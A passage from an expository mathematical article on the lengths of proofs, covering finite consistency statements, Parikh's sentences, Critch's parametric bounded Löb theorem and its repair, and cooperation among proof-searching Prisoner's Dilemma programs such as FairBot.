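4. A proof of ¬□ₘ⊥ therefore becomes a proof of Dₙ when we add a few lines. By line 1 the result has more than n symbols, so the proof of ¬□ₘ⊥ has almost n, which is m^(1/c).

The bound improves as the check in line 2 takes less work. Pudlák later raised the bound to roughly n/(log n)² for proof systems with a rule that lets a proof name an object with a given property once it has shown that one exists.

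Friedman's bound implies the second incompleteness theorem. Con(T) is equivalent to "for all n, ¬□ₙ⊥". If T proved this, substituting a numeral for n would give a proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ with about log n symbols, which for large n is fewer than the n^ε the bound requires. Pudlák calls this argument unnatural but sometimes useful. He used such estimates to show that S₂, which extends Buss's theory S¹₂ to induction for all bounded formulas, does not prove the consistency of S¹₂ even for proofs that contain only bounded formulas. This ruled out one way of showing that S₂ is stronger than S¹₂.

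Friedman also asked whether ¬□ₙ⊥ has proofs of polynomial length. Pudlák proved in 1986 that it does, contrary to what the analogy with Gödel's theorem might suggest. His result covers PA, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory and every finitely axiomatized theory that can code finite sequences of its objects. A proof with n symbols contains only formulas of complexity below n, so one partial truth predicate is enough. T proves that the first line of any such proof is true, then the first two lines, and so on. This takes at most n separate steps and no induction axiom for the truth predicate, so the argument also works for IΣ1, which does not prove the consistency of each of its finite parts. Most of the argument is devoted to keeping the truth predicate, and the proofs of its basic properties, down to polynomial length.

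### Finite consistency of a stronger theory

So T has fairly short proofs of its own finite consistency. Pudlák thinks the real finite counterpart of Gödel's theorem concerns proofs of the finite consistency of other theories, because for him the theorem's important consequence is that no consistent theory proves the consistency of all other consistent theories. He conjectures that *for every theory S there is a consistent theory T such that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest proofs in S of T's finite consistency statements.* A stronger conjecture is that this holds whenever T proves Con(S). For example, PA would then have no polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements for PA + Con(PA).

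S can have polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of T even when T proves more than S. Pavel Hrubeš modified Rosser's sentence to show that, for suitable finitely axiomatized theories S, there is a true Π1 sentence φ that S does not prove, although S has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of S + φ. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives a less artificial case, in which PA has such proofs for PA plus the weakened axiom of slow consistency.

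Pudlák's conjecture will be hard to prove because it implies that P ≠ NP, and even that NP ≠ coNP. Suppose NP = coNP. Then whenever no short string passes some quick check, there is a short certificate of this that a program can verify quickly. We could take as axioms all the true statements of this kind, each padded with an encoding of its certificate. The resulting theory would have polynomial proofs of the finite consistency of every consistent theory, contrary to the conjecture.

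The conjecture is also connected to propositional logic. A propositional proof system is any method of proving tautologies whose proofs a program can check in polynomial time. It is *optimal* if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. Jan Krajíček and Pudlák proved that an optimal system exists if and only if the conjecture is false. Kolář (2026) recounts this result in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes*, but the paper's own argument is unreliable. Kolář takes Friedman's bound to show that a theory has no polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency, but Pudlák's upper bound, which the paper also states, gives such proofs.

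Chow considers someone who doubts PA but trusts a much weaker system S. This person might be satisfied to learn that any contradiction in PA is too long for anyone to find. But if PA has no polynomial finite consistency proofs in S, a proof in S that excludes contradictions with up to n symbols will in general be much longer than n symbols. Any proof short enough to read would then exclude only contradictions far shorter than itself, so searching for a contradiction might still seem worthwhile.

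### Parikh's sentences

The sentences Dₙ also show that proving a sentence can take far longer than proving that it has a proof. Rohit Parikh discovered this phenomenon in 1971. T has a short proof of □Dₙ by cases. If Dₙ has a proof with at most n symbols, then it has a proof. If it has no proof that short, then Dₙ is true by definition and a finite check confirms it, so Dₙ has a proof by Σ1-completeness inside T.

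This argument is the same for every n, so T has a proof of □Dₙ with about log n symbols plus a constant. For n = 10¹⁰⁰, a patient person could write out that proof, but a proof of Dₙ itself would have more symbols than the observable universe has atoms. We can widen the gap by choosing a larger n with a short description, such as a tower of 2s.

T proves Dₙ, so it also proves the reflection instance □Dₙ→Dₙ. But combining any proof of this instance with the short proof of □Dₙ gives a proof of Dₙ, so the instance has no proof much shorter than n symbols. Instances of reflection can therefore require long proofs even when Löb's theorem allows them.

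### Why a bounded Löb theorem needs a parameter

Löb's theorem becomes false if we just replace □ by □ₖ. When A is ⊥, the hypothesis □ₖA→A becomes ¬□ₖ⊥, which a consistent T proves. T proves □ₖA→A for every sentence A and every particular k, because it either proves A or refutes □ₖA.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, avoids this by treating all limits at once. He replaces A with a formula A(k) and the limit with a function f(k). The new hypothesis is that T proves "for all k, if A(k) has a proof with at most f(k) symbols, then A(k)". For A(k) = ⊥ and f(k) = k, this statement is Con(T), so a consistent T no longer proves it.

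The limit cannot grow too slowly. Any proof of A(k) contains A(k), and therefore the numeral for k. If f(k) is smaller than the length of that numeral, A(k) never has a proof within the limit, so the hypothesis holds trivially and implies nothing about A(k). Proving a bounded theorem therefore requires counting the symbols that each derivability condition adds. In Critch's proof system, which allows abbreviations so that a long formula has to appear only once, the amounts are as follows.

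| Step | Bounded version |
|---|---|
| D1 | If A has a proof with k symbols, □ₖA has one with at most E(k). |
| D2 | If A→B has a proof with a symbols and A has one with b, then B has one with at most a + b + c, where c is a constant. |
| D3 | T proves the bounded version of D1 as an implication. |
| Substitution | If T proves "for all k, A(k)", each A(k) has a proof with about log k symbols plus a constant. |

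The function E measures how much longer a proof becomes when we write out its verification as a formal proof. Critch did not prove a bound on E, but he argued from known efficient codings that it should be roughly linear for practical theorem provers. His theorem, which appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, reads as follows in the 2016 preprint:

*Suppose that f is computable and outgrows E(C log k) for every constant C. If T proves that, for all k, A(k) holds whenever it has a proof with at most f(k) symbols, then there is a number K such that T proves A(k) for all k > K.*

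One function *outgrows* another if it eventually exceeds every constant multiple of the other. If E is linear, the condition is just that f outgrows log k.

The proof uses functions g and h between log k and f(k), such that g outgrows log k, h outgrows E(g(k)), and f outgrows h. Let □ᶠ, □ᵍ and □ʰ denote provability by proofs of at most f(k), g(k) and h(k) symbols, respectively. A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas gives a formula B(k) such that T proves, for all k, B(k) ↔ (□ᵍB(k)→A(k)). The following lines are theorems of T for all sufficiently large k.

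1. B(k) → (□ᵍB(k)→A(k)) has a proof with about log k symbols, because it is an instance of a single theorem.
2. □ᵍB(k) → (□ʰ□ᵍB(k) → □ᶠA(k)), by using D2 twice. Joining the proofs takes g(k) + h(k) symbols plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f(k).
3. □ᵍB(k) → □ʰ□ᵍB(k), by D3, because E(g(k)) is less than h(k).
4. □ᵍB(k) → A(k), from lines 2 and 3 and the hypothesis.
5. B(k), by the choice of B.
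6. □ᵍB(k), because line 5 is one theorem with a proof of fixed length, so its instances need only about log k symbols, which is less than g(k).
7. A(k), from lines 4 and 6.

Apart from the limits, this is Löb's own proof. K has to be large enough for the comparisons in lines 2, 3 and 6 to hold.

### T must prove that the limit grows

Those comparisons are steps inside T, so T has to *prove* that f(k) eventually exceeds the other lengths. The preprint assumes only that this is true, and infers without argument that T proves it. A variant of Feferman's cautious list of axioms shows that the difference matters.

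Let f(k) be k if no proof of ⊥ in T has at most k symbols, and 0 otherwise. This function is computable. If T is consistent, f(k) is always k, and T proves f(k) = k for each particular k. So f grows as fast as the theorem requires, provided that E is at most polynomial. Now let A(k) be ⊥. The hypothesis is that no contradiction has a proof with at most f(k) symbols, and T proves this for all k:

- If f(k) is k, the definition of f says that no contradiction has a proof that short.
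- If f(k) is 0, the statement is trivial because no proof has 0 symbols.

The theorem would then give a proof of ⊥ in T. So the theorem as stated in the preprint is false if T is consistent. The theorem's proof fails at line 2, because T would prove its own consistency if it could show that f(k) keeps growing.

The repair is to assume that T proves the comparisons. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls this requirement "internal domination" and says it still has to be established for a specific system and coding. For limits with a simple definition, such as k or k², T easily proves how fast they grow, but T must also prove a bound on E. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give a version, based on the journal article, in which the limit is k itself, so the example above does not arise. They checked it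 in Lean for one theory without assuming any bound on E.

### FairBot

Critch wanted a bounded theorem to analyse programs that reason about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. So each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

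Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out in 2004 that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself achieves mutual cooperation when it plays a copy. However, adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. FairBot, which Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied in 2014, responds to its opponent's behavior rather than the exact text of its opponent's code. It searches for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, and cooperates exactly when such a proof exists.

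Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let A be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If A has a proof, both proof searches succeed and both programs cooperate. PA can verify this from their code, so PA ⊢ □A→A, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ A. The searches therefore succeed. PA also proves the converse, A→□A, so A is a Henkin sentence. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that what PA proves about the programs' actions is true.

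FairBot's search has no limit, so it never finishes if no proof exists. The program FairBotₖ searches only proofs with at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. Let A(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". T proves □ₖA(k)→A(k) for all k, because FairBotₖ cooperates with itself if it finds a proof of A(k) with at most k symbols. The bounded theorem with limit k then gives a single proof that A(k) holds for all k > K. For a particular k > K, the resulting proof of A(k) needs only about log k symbols, so for large enough k, FairBotₖ finds a proof and cooperates.

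For very small k, no proof fits within the limit and both programs defect. Critch reports that when he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens for large k, all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The mistake is to assume that a proof of cooperation must follow one search inside the other without end, when the seven lines above do not simulate any search.

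Critch extended the result to programs with different code and different limits. A program is *fair* if T proves that the program cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof within the program's limit. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if both have large enough limits and each limit includes an allowance for the length of the opponent's code. The allowance is necessary because the sentence to be proved mentions the opponent. If E is linear, an allowance that grows slightly faster than the length of the code is enough.

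Duclaux and colleagues used the bounded theorem to correct a published example about a program that defects exactly when it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect". Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had stated in 2022 that this program cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Let P be "this program defects". Whatever the opponent does, a proof of P gives a slightly longer proof of "if I cooperate, you defect", because P makes "I cooperate" false. The program defects if it finds this longer proof, so P follows from its own provability. By the bounded theorem, the program therefore defects against every opponent once its limit on proof length is large enough.

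### Proving that a search has failed

Löb's theorem helps when a program's action depends on a search that succeeds, but failed searches are harder to handle. If A has no proof with at most k symbols, T proves ¬□ₖA, but that proof may need more than k symbols. Suppose a program searches for a proof with at most k symbols that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. "This program defects" is then the sentence Dₖ from Friedman's argument. The program defects, but this has no proof with at most k symbols.

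The outcome of some games between programs depends on this proof length. For example, suppose FairBotₖ plays a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is a certain third program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. FairBotₖ is not that third program, so the search fails and the opponent cooperates. But FairBotₖ cooperates only if it can prove in at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates, and that proof has to show that a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails.

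We saw that ¬□A implies Con(T) for every A. Similarly, in the bounded version, a proof that the search fails yields a proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ for some n only slightly smaller than k. So if FairBotₖ succeeds, T has a proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ with only about n symbols. Neither Pudlák's polynomial bound nor Friedman's lower bound is strong enough to settle whether such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues prove only how the outcome depends on the answer.

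They settled another case by symmetry. CupodBotₖ cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, so its code is FairBotₖ's with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Their theory is PA with two constants for the actions and an axiom that makes one of them 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the constants turns every proof into another proof of the same length. When FairBotₖ plays CupodBotₖ, the exchange also swaps the sentences that the two programs try to prove, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBotₖ would have proved that CupodBotₖ cooperates when it defects, which is impossible because the theory is sound. So both fail, FairBotₖ defects and CupodBotₖ cooperates. This holds for every k, but the argument requires a theory in which the two actions are interchangeable.

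### How large does k have to be?

None of these results gives a number K above which two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate. The Lean development of Duclaux and colleagues comes closest. It builds on the library of Saitou and Noguchi, fixes the theory and the coding, and counts every symbol of a proof. Critch expected E to grow linearly, but the development proves only that E is at most a polynomial of degree 16. AI agents wrote most of the code, and about 96,000 of its 159,000 lines are devoted to proving this bound.

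A polynomial E is enough because Löb's argument applies E only to lengths close to log k, and any fixed power of log k is much smaller than k once k is large enough. But even if every constant were 1, the 16th power of log k (to base 2) would stay below k only from about k = 2¹⁰⁸ on, a number with 33 digits. FairBotₖ may not need a limit that large, because checking a proof may take far less work than the bound allows.

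The development does not compute K from this bound either. Like Saitou and Noguchi, Duclaux and colleagues often argue through models, which shows that a proof exists but not how long it is. This lets them prove that a threshold exists without calculating its value.

In September 2026 Levine asked how many symbols the shortest proof of A can require, in terms of k and the length of A, if T proves □A→A with k symbols and □ has no limit on length. With binary numerals and an efficient coding, Löb's ten-line proof gives a polynomial bound in principle. The step that adds the most length applies D1 to the proof of B, and Pudlák takes it as a basic fact that the formal verification of a proof is at most polynomially longer than the proof. For Parikh's sentences, by contrast, no such bound leads from a proof of □A to a proof of A. Nobody has supplied a polynomial with explicit constants for a standard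 system.

Levine suggests first working out an explicit K for one system and coding. One could also start by running a bounded proof search in a weak system for particular pairs of programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. It is not known whether this k grows only polynomially with the length of the programs.
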